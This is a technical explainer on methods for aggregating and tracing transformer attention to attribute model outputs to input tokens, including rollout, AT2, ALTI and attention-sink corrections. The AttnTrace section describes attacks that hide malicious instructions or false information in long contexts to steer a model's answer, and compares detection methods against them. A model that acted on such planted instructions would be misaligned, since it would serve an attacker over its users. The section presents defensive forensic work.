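Suppose 20 of the 1,024 heads give token A a weight of 0.60 and the rest give it 0.001. Every head gives token B 0.02. One other head gives token C 0.70, and the rest give it 0.001. None of the 21 heads that give A or C a high weight is in the last layer.

| Method | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 1,024 heads | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.002 | B |
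| Maximum over all heads | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | C |
| Mean of the last layer's 32 heads | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | B |
| Mean of the 20 heads | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.001 | A |

The mean ranks B first because only 2% of the heads attend to A. A would rank above B if 33 heads (3.2%) each gave it an attention weight of 0.60, but there can easily be fewer than 33 heads copying from the context. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lin and colleagues found only about 13 retrieval heads active at a typical step, and 13 heads with these weights would give A a mean below 0.009.

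The maximum detects A's 20 heads but ranks C above A because of a single head. Among 1,024 heads, one may well attend strongly to something irrelevant at any given step. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token would give that token a high maximum at every step of the answer.

With the last layer alone, the result depends on how many of the 20 heads are in that layer. With one, A would score 0.0197, just below B, and with two it would score 0.038, almost twice as much as B.

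A selected set of heads can give the clearest result, but the selection must be based on something other than the attention being reported. Choosing 20 heads because they attend to A and then reporting that A scores 0.60 is circular. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much each head contributed to the score of the correct answer on a long-context retrieval task. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many were nearly inactive, and the important heads were concentrated in deeper layers.

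Tan and colleagues then built a model that keeps ordinary attention only in the heads that matter most for retrieval and uses a more efficient mechanism in the rest. With seven efficient heads for each ordinary one, it matched the long-context performance of a design with three efficient layers for each ordinary layer. This suggests that they had selected heads that were good at retrieval, but because they retrained the model after the change, it doesn't show what the other heads did originally.

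### Why heads attend to the first token

Attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their content warrants, complicate all these methods. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that the first token has the highest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. This token is often a special marker that begins every text.

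Softmax is part of the reason a head may give most of its weight to a token with a short value vector. Each row of attention weights has to sum to 1, even if nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Putting most of the weight on such a token can make the head effectively inactive at that step.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) examines a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In the paper's example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

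Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also prevent too much mixing, which over many layers could make the vectors of different tokens nearly indistinguishable. Heads that attend to a sink mix very little. When the researchers changed a single word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if they had removed the marker at the start of the text.

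If this explanation is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Small models that the team trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The first token therefore gets at least 62% of all attention in the largest model. A passage can have a lower mean weight in that model than in the smallest one simply because the sink is larger.

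The first token is easy to exclude because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. If it is always the same marker, its vectors are the same for every prompt and contain nothing about the prompt's content. Other sinks, such as full stops, come later in the text and may have collected information from the words before them, so removing their weights could discard something useful.

A replay must still include the marker, because without it the attention rows could come from a model that is barely working. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with the marker always in first position. Removing the marker cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 2.69 to 7.56.

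### How a sink can reverse a comparison

Suppose a passage's attention share rises from 0.10 to 0.15 between two steps, while the sink's falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

| Step | Sink | Passage | Other tokens | Passage's share without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The passage's raw share of attention rises by half, but its share excluding the sink falls by a quarter. This is because the sink's share drops by 0.20, of which 0.05 goes to the passage and 0.15 to the other tokens.

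The raw weights and the rescaled share are both correct, but they measure different things. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the raw weights show how strongly the head reads from each part of the text, and the head reads more strongly from the passage at the later step. The rescaled share shows how selective the head is among the tokens that contribute to its output, and the head has become less selective for the passage. A study that reports only one could find that attention to the passage rose or fell, depending on which it reports.

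With several heads, the result also depends on whether researchers exclude the sink and rescale before or after averaging. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.98, the passage 0.015 and other tokens 0.005, while another gives them 0.20, 0.08 and 0.72. Excluding the sink, the passage's share is 75% in the first head and 10% in the second, so the average is 42.5%. If researchers average the raw rows first and then exclude the sink, the passage's share is only 11.6%. Rescaling first gives the two heads equal weight even though the first is nearly inactive, with only 2% of its attention outside the sink.

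Some newer models have much weaker sinks because a gate multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so a head can be inactive without attending to a sink. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, reports that such a gate reduces the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3.5 uses one in its ordinary attention layers. The gate reduces the need to correct for the sink, but the attention weights no longer show which heads are inactive. A head may attend to an ordinary passage while the gate removes most of its output, so an average over heads should take the gate values into account.

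### AT2: a learned coefficient for each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the mean's equal weights with learned ones. Their method, AT2, scores each source, which can be a token, a sentence or a longer part of the text:

score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) · A(l, h, s)

The sum runs over all heads. A(l, h, s) is the attention from head h in layer l to source s, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. θ(l, h) is that head's coefficient. If all the coefficients are equal and positive, AT2 ranks sources the same way the mean does. In the example with tokens A, B and C, coefficients of 1 for the 20 heads and 0 for the others would rank A first.

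Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients by removing parts of the text and measuring what happened:

1. They had the model answer a prompt and chose a sentence from its answer.
2. They removed a random half of the sources, on average, by blocking every head in every layer from attending to them.
3. They recorded the probability of the same sentence without those sources.
4. They adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources correlated as strongly as possible with the sentence's log-odds, a rescaled version of its probability.

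The coefficients started equal, so training began from the plain mean. Each training set had 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which took about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new answer requires no removals.

The team tested the method on three models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles (CNN DailyMail) and answered questions from supplied text (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from DROP, which requires reasoning about a passage, and Global Opinions QA, which asks for opinions on world issues. For this model, the sources included its own reasoning. The team used 400 test examples from each dataset.

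One measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the answer's actual probabilities after many random removals and those predicted from the scores, so it also tests whether the lower-ranked sources have sensible scores.

AT2 beat plain averaging and a gradient-based method on both tasks. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to each answer, which needs at least 32 extra runs per answer. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The paper presents these scores in charts without giving exact figures. On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half as long as a single run of the model, even when it had to recompute the attention weights from saved vectors.

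Mean attention can be misleading, as it was for an answer by Phi-3.5-mini about an American football match. The model wrote that a kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the source text, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended to apparently unrelated parts. The mean gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the statement.

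The location of the useful heads varied by model. Phi-3.5-mini's largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while those of the other two models were spread more evenly. A rule such as "use the middle layers" would therefore suit Phi-3.5-mini better than the other two. Within a model, coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

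Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to choose which passages to keep in HotpotQA prompts, where two passages are relevant and the rest are distractors. Across 4,000 questions, AT2's selections improved the model's answers more than selections made by plain averaging or by a separately fitted model with 32 removals.

AT2 has limits that better coefficients can't fix. Its coefficients are the same at every decoding step, so a head that is useful for copying a number counts just as much when the model writes "the". The score is a sum, so it can't represent interactions between sources. For example, if either of two passages is enough to produce the answer, removing one may change nothing while removing both changes a lot. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that attention affects the whole predicted distribution, not just the token drawn from it. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and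 "dog" 0.4, it has probably attended to evidence for both.

### What AttnTrace found wrong with plain averages

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) tested averaging on a security problem. An attacker hides a malicious instruction or false information in a long text, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and an investigator has to find the text responsible. The baseline averages attention over all layers and heads, and over all tokens of the answer and of each candidate text.

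One criticism by Wang and colleagues concerns averaging attention over a text's tokens. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, which they suspect collect information about the whole sentence. The remaining weights are mostly noise. Suppose 5 of a passage's 100 tokens have a weight of 0.01 and the rest have 0.0001. The passage's mean is slightly below 0.0006, so it ranks behind a passage whose tokens all have a weight of 0.0006. Averaging only the five highest weights in each passage gives 0.01 and 0.0006, which reverses the ranking.

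Their other criticism is that attention disperses when several texts could produce the same answer. They prove an upper bound on the highest weight among m tokens that support the answer:

highest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp[−‖q‖ · √(2mλ/d)])

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the query vector, d is its number of components, and λ measures how much the m keys differ. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the bound becomes 1/m. Ten copies of the same instruction can then get a weight of at most 0.1 each, although any one of them might be enough to cause the answer. In a test on HotpotQA with a fixed text length, the highest weight on a malicious token fell as the researchers added more malicious texts.

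AttnTrace scores each text by its five most-attended tokens. It also runs the model on 30 random selections of 40% of the texts and averages the scores, so that fewer malicious texts compete for attention in each run. The table shows precision for Llama-3.1-8B, measured as the fraction of the five top-scoring texts that were malicious.

| Attack and dataset | Plain average | AT2 | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
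| Hidden instructions, MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Hidden instructions, NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Hidden instructions, QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| False information, Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| False information, HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| False information, MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

AttnTrace did best throughout, even though it also averages over all layers and heads. Its gains come from the other averages, so weighting heads equally was apparently not the main problem on this task. The extra runs slow it to about 22 seconds per answer on MuSiQue, compared with 2 for the plain average.

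AT2 beat the plain average at finding hidden instructions but lost to it at finding false information. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because attention disperses and the important heads depend on the task. Dispersion also affects the plain average, so the choice of heads more likely explains AT2's lower scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found AT2's coefficients fairly robust to the choice of training data, but they tested them on ordinary questions, not on texts planted to deceive the model.

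Wang and colleagues also traced answers from GPT-5, whose attention weights aren't public, by replaying them through Llama-3.1-8B. On MuSiQue they found 92% of the malicious texts, compared with 93% for Llama's own answers. Llama's attention evidently linked the answer to the right text, but it can't show what GPT-5 attended to.

### When the result depends on the layer

An average over layers can also hide a large difference between them. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) studied ways of adapting Gemma 2 2B to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on, without changing the model itself. One of these methods, prompt tuning, trains vectors that go in front of the prompt as if they were the embeddings of extra tokens.

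When the researchers blocked access to the learned vectors, accuracy fell back to its level without adaptation, which shows that the model depended on them. With 20 vectors, the share of attention on them, averaged over heads, peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and fell to 0.021 in the final layer. A study that measured attention only in the final layer might therefore wrongly conclude that the model did not use the vectors.

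Earlier layers had probably already copied information from the learned vectors to the comment's tokens. The masking test supports the claim that access to the vectors matters, but it doesn't show that they matter most at layer 7.

The pattern was the opposite for prefix tuning, which supplies learned keys and values to every layer instead of adding vectors at the input. The share rose from 0.523 to 0.940 over the layers and stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 during generation. The prefix had 500 positions rather than 20 and came from a different training run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it shows that the final layer can have either the lowest or the highest share, even in the same underlying model.

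In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) found a layer-dependent effect with a simpler change, inserting a long row of slashes between the system prompt and a maths question. This slightly improved the answers of several models. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 72.3% to 74.6%.

Adding slashes to a prompt can change the average attention weight that each original token receives from later tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, this weight fell consistently in layer 1, but layers 2 and 3 showed no systematic difference between prompts with and without the slashes.

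Dilution predicts the regular fall in layer 1, because the slashes can't change the other tokens' queries and keys there, apart from the effect of position. From layer 2 onwards, the slashes can affect both, so a token can gain or lose attention weight.

It is unclear how far this applies to other layers and models. The layer comparison covers three layers of one model, but an appendix to the paper describes the same fall in most layers, with plots of selected heads from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Averaging over all layers would be a poor test of either description, since the first layer of a 28-layer model has less than 4% of the weight in the average.

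### Layers with a short window or no attention weights

An all-layer mean is hardest to interpret when some layers use a sliding window, which limits each token to attending to a fixed number of recent tokens. The 52 layers of Muse Glimmer 30B, a model from October 2026, repeat a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one global layer, which can attend to the whole context (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for maths and search in which 27 of the 32 layers have a window of only 128 tokens and the other five are global. Google's Gemma 3 has a similar ratio, with five windowed layers for each global one.

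Suppose ZGCM-1 answers a 100-token prompt, and every layer gives the prompt 40% of its attention for as long as all of it is in the window. The all-layer mean is then 0.40. The prompt starts to leave the windows at the 29th generated token and is completely outside them from the 128th. If the five global layers still give it 40%, the mean is now

(5 × 0.40 + 27 × 0) / 32 = 0.0625

The mean has fallen by 84%, although attention in the global layers hasn't changed. The same calculation for Muse Glimmer gives a fall from 0.40 to 0.10, but only after more than 2,000 generated tokens. In a plot of the all-layer mean, the prompt could therefore appear to lose importance at a point that depends on the window size.

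Once the prompt tokens have left the windows, their weight is exactly zero in most layers, whereas ordinary dilution leaves them some weight in every row. Rescaling the mean over the prompt tokens would hide that it now represents only five layers. The first token also leaves the windows, which changes the size of the attention sink in the all-layer mean. Averaging the global and windowed layers separately avoids mixing these effects.

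Other models have layers without softmax attention. In Qwen3.5, only a quarter of the layers use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why*. The rest use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix and updates it with each new token. These layers keep no separate keys for earlier tokens, so they have no softmax weights to average. An "all-layer" mean for Qwen3.5 therefore covers only a quarter of its layers. HydraHead mixes the two mechanisms within a layer, so even a single-layer mean would include only some of the heads.

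The missing layers can help determine where the others attend. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models, linear-attention layers help build the query that softmax layers use to look up information. The softmax weights can show which passage the model retrieved, but not how the linear layers helped select it.

### When a plain average is good enough

Despite these problems, averaging has practical advantages. The mean is stable: a change of 0.3 in one head's weight moves a mean over 1,024 heads by about 0.0003, but could move the maximum by 0.3. Averaging also requires no training data and no decision about which heads matter, so it is easy to reproduce.

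Averaging over layers instead of selecting one also reduces the risk of finding a pattern by chance. Suppose a researcher examines 32 layers separately, and each has a 5% chance of showing a spurious effect. If the layers were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 81%. Real layers resemble one another, so the chance is probably lower. Even so, a layer chosen because it gave the clearest heat map still needs testing on new examples.

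Plain averaging also works acceptably in some cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that it was the best attention-based method tested in earlier work on attributing answers to their context. For some models, it was nearly as accurate as methods that remove parts of the text, but for others it was very inaccurate. In the *AttnTrace* tests with false information, the plain average took less than a second per answer. On MS MARCO it reached a precision of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for TracLLM, a removal-based method that took 96 seconds. On HotpotQA, TracLLM had the higher precision, at 0.80 compared with 0.75.

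Averaging is therefore a reasonable starting point if researchers first check it against removals on a sample of answers from the same model and task. Reporting how many heads exceed some weight, such as 0.1, recovers some of the information lost in the mean. For tokens A, B and C, the counts would be 20, 0 and 1.

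## Following attention through successive layers

Averaging attention weights over layers treats a weight in layer 20 the same as one in layer 1, although they mean different things. In layer 1, the vector at each position is the embedding of that position's token, so a high weight on a position is a high weight on that token. By later layers, earlier heads have added information from other positions to each vector. A weight in a later layer shows which position a head attended to, but not which tokens the information came from.

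Several methods are designed to trace attention weights in deep layers back to the input tokens. The best known is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. It needs an assumption about how much of each vector passes through a layer unchanged, and that assumption can determine which token ranks first.

### Three tokens and two layers

For example, suppose a model with two layers of one head each processes a text of three tokens. To explain the prediction made at token 3, rollout needs all of layer 1's attention rows but only token 3's row from layer 2.

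| Row | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, query at token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, query at token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, query at token 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, query at token 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, position 3 gives position 2 an attention weight of 0.8. But in layer 1, position 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.8. If attention were the only way for information to move up the layers, most of what position 3 reads from position 2 would have come from token 1.

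Rollout multiplies the weights along every path from token 3 down to an input token, then adds up the paths. Token 1 has three of them:

- through position 1: 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- through position 2: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- through position 3: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Token 1 therefore scores 0.75, and the same calculation gives 0.18 for token 2 and 0.07 for token 3. Multiplying layer 2's matrix by layer 1's computes all these scores at once, and each additional layer requires one more multiplication.

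This calculation leaves out the residual path, through which each position keeps its old content. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, the paper that introduced rollout, write the layer's output as (A + I) times its input, where A is the attention matrix averaged over heads and I is the identity matrix, which stands for each position's own vector. They then halve the sum so that every row still adds up to 1:

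0.5 A + 0.5 I

With this change, position 2 consists of 0.4 token 1 and 0.6 token 2 after layer 1. Token 3's row in layer 2 becomes 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The table compares the results with a plain mean of token 3's two rows.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two rows | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Token 2 |
| Rollout, attention only | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | Token 1 |
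| Rollout, equal residual weight | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.47 | Token 3 |

The methods use the same attention weights, but each ranks a different token first. The equal split is also only one possibility. If attention made up 20% of each layer's output instead of 50%, token 3 would score 0.77. If it made up more than about 63%, token 1 would come first again. The right share can't be determined from the attention weights, because they don't measure the size of the vectors that the layer adds together.

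### Attention flow and the 2020 tests

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a token's score is the most that could flow to it through the whole network. With the residual path included, the three tokens in the example score 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55. Flow separates them much less than rollout does because it measures how much information could get through, while rollout divides a fixed amount among the tokens.

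Flow also requires a lot of computation. The amount grows with the fourth power of the text length, so a text twice as long takes 16 times as much. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token with an "unknown" marker, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and correlated those changes with the attention scores. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

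| Scores from | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention weights from the middle layers were useless, but applying rollout or flow made them useful. Raw attention in layer 1 did almost as well as rollout over all six layers, without tracing attention through the network. That makes sense, since layer 1 is the only layer where positions still match words exactly.

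Abnar and Zuidema got much weaker results on DistilBERT, a pre-trained model they tested on movie-review sentences. The correlation with input gradients, another measure of importance, was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of about 0.2, those differences are weak evidence that any of the methods is better than the others. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adds that the 2020 tests compared the new methods only with raw attention and had no benchmark independent of the model being explained.

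Neither of the tested models had a causal mask, which nearly every current language model has. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the mask would bias both methods towards the first tokens. They recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying either.

### Why rollout drifts to the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved how far this bias goes. Their theorem covers a causal model that consists only of attention layers, with one head each, no residual path and no positional encoding. It makes two further assumptions:

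1. The norms of the query and key matrices stay below some constant in every layer.
2. The product of the value matrices from the first layer up to any later one also stays bounded.

For a text of fixed length, these assumptions guarantee that every visible token gets at least some minimum weight ε in every layer. After t layers, the rollout weight of any token j after the first is at most

C · [1 − (j − 1)ε]^t

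where C is a constant below 1. This shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token ends up with all the weight, whatever the text contains.

The first token ends up with most of the rollout weight because every other position passes at least ε to it in each layer, and none of that weight returns, since the first token attends only to itself. If every layer in the three-token example used layer 1's weights, token 3 would give token 1 only 0.10 of its attention in each layer, but the rollout weight of token 1 would be 0.76 after five layers and 0.96 after ten.

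The theorem's bound is too loose to show how fast this happens in a real model. With 1,000 tokens and the average gap of 5.7 between highest and lowest scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, ε would be around 0.000003. After 80 layers, the guaranteed minimum weight on the first token would still be below 0.03%. In actual rollouts, weight shifts to the first token much faster, because the average weight on earlier positions is far above the minimum and many heads use the first token as an attention sink.

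Wu and colleagues extended the result to other masks. A sliding window slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the model lets the first K tokens attend to one another and every later token attend to all of them, the weight ends up spread over those K tokens.

Positional encodings can work against the drift. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score by m times the distance to the attended token, so within one layer nearby tokens have an advantage. Over t layers, though, there are many more paths to distant tokens. Wu and colleagues show that the two effects roughly balance at a distance of

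t / (e^m − 1)

With m = 0.5, that is about 49 tokens back after 32 layers and 99 after 64. The rollout can peak dozens of tokens earlier than the nearest token even when every layer favours the nearest one.

They also trained small attention-only networks to look up a label in a short list, with the answer equally likely to be at any position. Adding layers shifted the networks' accuracy towards early positions with every positional encoding they tried. Training therefore doesn't automatically undo the effect the theorem describes, at least in networks without a residual path.

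### Measuring the residual path's share

Large language models don't behave as the attention-only theorem predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, found that the most influential tokens tend to be at both ends of a text, with less influence in the middle. Their explanation is that the residual path carries far more than rollout usually assumes. They replace the fixed half with a share λ that differs from layer to layer:

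R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

Multiplying these matrices gives the rollout. Attention-only rollout is the case λ = 1, and Abnar and Zuidema's version is λ = ½.

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ by comparing the lengths of the residual vector x before the layer, the attention output a, and their sum y.

λ = (‖y‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖y‖)

If the existing vector x has length 10 and the attention output a has length 2, λ is about 0.11 when they are perpendicular, 0.17 when they point the same way, and zero when they point in opposite directions. So λ depends on whether the attention output reinforces the existing vector or cancels part of it. Computing λ requires only an ordinary run of the model, without any measurement of influence.

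The share λ makes a large difference in a deep model. After 32 layers, the weight that the last token keeps through the residual path alone is about two parts in ten billion with λ = ½, and 3.4% with λ = 0.1.

At infinite depth, the rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ over all layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some of its own weight. A fixed λ, however small, adds up to infinity, so the rollout always collapses eventually. The proof relies on assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, plus a limit on how strongly the positional encoding can favour one token over another. This condition cannot be tested on a real model, because any finite number of layers has a finite sum. The theorem does imply that, in practice, total mixing matters, not just depth.

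According to the theory, at finite depth the causal mask shifts weight towards the start of the text, while a stronger residual path or a positional encoding that favours recent tokens keeps weight near the end. Together these effects can produce the U shape, although Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample in which the middle token has the highest weight.

### A close match to average profiles

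Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the theory with measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They tested each model on 256-token texts from three collections, for a total of 30 settings. They mainly measured influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted token responded to a small change in each input embedding, averaged over all the texts at each position.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the weight in one profile has to move, on average, to turn it into the other, with 1 being the full length of the text. The mean distance to measured influence was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 for rollout with equal residual weight, and 0.09 for the adaptive version, which uses the measured λ. The adaptive version was closest in all 30 settings.

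Much of this improvement probably comes from avoiding the collapse. When a rollout puts all its weight on the first token, its distance is the average position of the measured influence, so 0.62 means that the influence was centred about 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile is centred at 50%, so its distance would be at least 0.12. The adaptive rollout's 0.09 is lower than that, but the difference is much smaller than the drop from 0.62.

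Further tests support the theory. When Herasimchyk and colleagues set each token's embedding to zero instead of using gradients, the mean distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. They also multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted from the original λ whether influence would shift towards the start or the end. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though the measured shifts were generally smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero. With 2,048 tokens, the adaptive version remained the best, but only narrowly for one 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, where equal residual weight scored 0.15 and the measured λ scored 0.14.

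All of these results concern profiles averaged over many texts. For the models with ALiBi, the researchers removed the content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the effect of distance, so swapping "France" and "the" in a prompt wouldn't change the prediction. For the other models, they averaged the matrices over the whole collection before multiplying them. The theory can therefore predict that position 3 usually has more influence than position 120, but it can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, such as "Paris".

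The profiles are still useful as a baseline for single answers. If a rollout heat map highlights the first few words, a researcher can check whether it does so more than the average profile for texts of that length. If not, the highlighting probably reflects the architecture.

### Counting what each token adds

Even with a good estimate of λ, rollout ignores the value vectors and output matrices, which can make a token's contribution large or small, or make it oppose the contributions of other tokens. The norm-based method of Kobayashi and colleagues accounts for both, and it improved word alignments in translation. A later version also includes the residual vector and the layer's normalisation.

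Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, point out that the length of the vector a token adds says nothing about its direction. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each contribution comes to the total. Let T(j) be everything that position j adds to the attention block's output at some position, summed over heads, and let y be that output. The score is

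c(j) = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T(j)‖)

where the length of a vector is the sum of its components' absolute values. ALTI rescales the scores in each row to sum to 1, then multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does. A position's own residual vector is part of its T, so ALTI needs no separate assumption about the residual path.

Taking direction into account can change which token ranks first. For example, three tokens add the vectors (4, 1), (−3, 0) and (1, 3), which sum to (2, 4). The vectors' ordinary lengths are 4.1, 3.0 and 3.2, so token 1 ranks first by length. ALTI scores the tokens 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so token 3 ranks first, because token 2 cancels most of what token 1 adds. However, ALTI gives the same score of zero to a token that strongly opposes the result and a token that adds nothing.

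Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on models that classify text. The table gives results for BERT, which has no causal mask. It shows how much the probability of the predicted class fell, on average, after they deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest (a larger fall is better).

| Method | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | Singular or plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
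| Norms, combined by rollout | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Adding the value and output matrices helped, and accounting for direction helped more. Plain rollout was the worst method in the comparison, even on the verb task, where it had done well in 2020. The gradient method, which doesn't use attention, did better than the norms throughout.

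ALTI describes how input tokens are mixed into the last layer's vector, but not how the model uses that vector to predict the next word. It therefore gives the same scores for "has" and "have" when a model could continue a sentence with either.

### From mixing to one particular word

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to single predictions. A word's final score, its logit, is the product of the residual vector and that word's column in the unembedding matrix. Each attended position in each layer therefore adds to the logit or subtracts from it.

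ALTI-Logit calculates these amounts and then uses ALTI to share them out among the input tokens. In the paper's example, the vectors at positions 2 and 3 add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the one at position 3. It therefore contributes

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

A simpler version, called Logit, skips the sharing and credits each position's whole amount to the token that was originally there.

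Unlike rollout, both versions can produce negative scores. *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers* (2021) describes rollout's lack of negative scores as a flaw, because contributions that should cancel accumulate instead. Signed scores can also help explain a model's choice between two words, by subtracting the scores for one from the scores for the other. For "A report about the Impressionists has", ALTI-Logit showed that GPT-2 relied on "report" in preferring "has" to "have", while the gradient and deletion methods pointed to other words.

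In tests on GPT-2 and other small language models, Logit and ALTI-Logit both identified the grammatically decisive word more consistently than gradients or deletion did. The two performed similarly except when that word was far from the prediction, where ALTI-Logit did better. This suggests that mixing matters more over longer distances. These tests assume that a model uses the word a grammarian would point to, so they measure how plausible an explanation looks more directly than whether it is true.

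The same logit calculation also improves word alignment in translation. Ferrando and colleagues calculated how much each source word raised the logit of the reference word, even when the model would have predicted a different word. In a German-English model, the error rate in the best layer fell from 48.6% with attention weights to 26.0% with the logit calculation. In a larger multilingual model, it fell from 96.4% to 27.3%.

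ALTI-Logit accounts for only part of the logit, because the feed-forward networks also add to it directly and the method doesn't trace those additions back to input tokens. Ferrando and colleagues studied these additions separately and found, for instance, one component in GPT-2 that favours plural nouns after "these" and "those". They recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool to use alongside others.

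### Rewarding consistency across layers

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, take the opposite approach to tracing every path. Their method, MACS, uses only the rows of the query that makes the current prediction and looks for tokens that get strong attention in every layer. At each step, it does the following:

1. It spreads the attention on already generated tokens evenly over the input tokens.
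2. In each layer, it takes the highest weight that any head gives to each input token.
3. It multiplies that weight by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so that one layer without attention can't reduce a token's score to zero.
4. It multiplies the results over all layers.

The product favours steady attention over occasional peaks. In a 32-layer model, a token with a highest weight of 0.3 in every layer scores more than twice as high as one with 0.9 in half the layers and zero in the others, even though the second has the higher mean. For the three-token example, MACS gives 0.08, 0.30 and 0.21, so token 2 ranks first, as it does under the mean.

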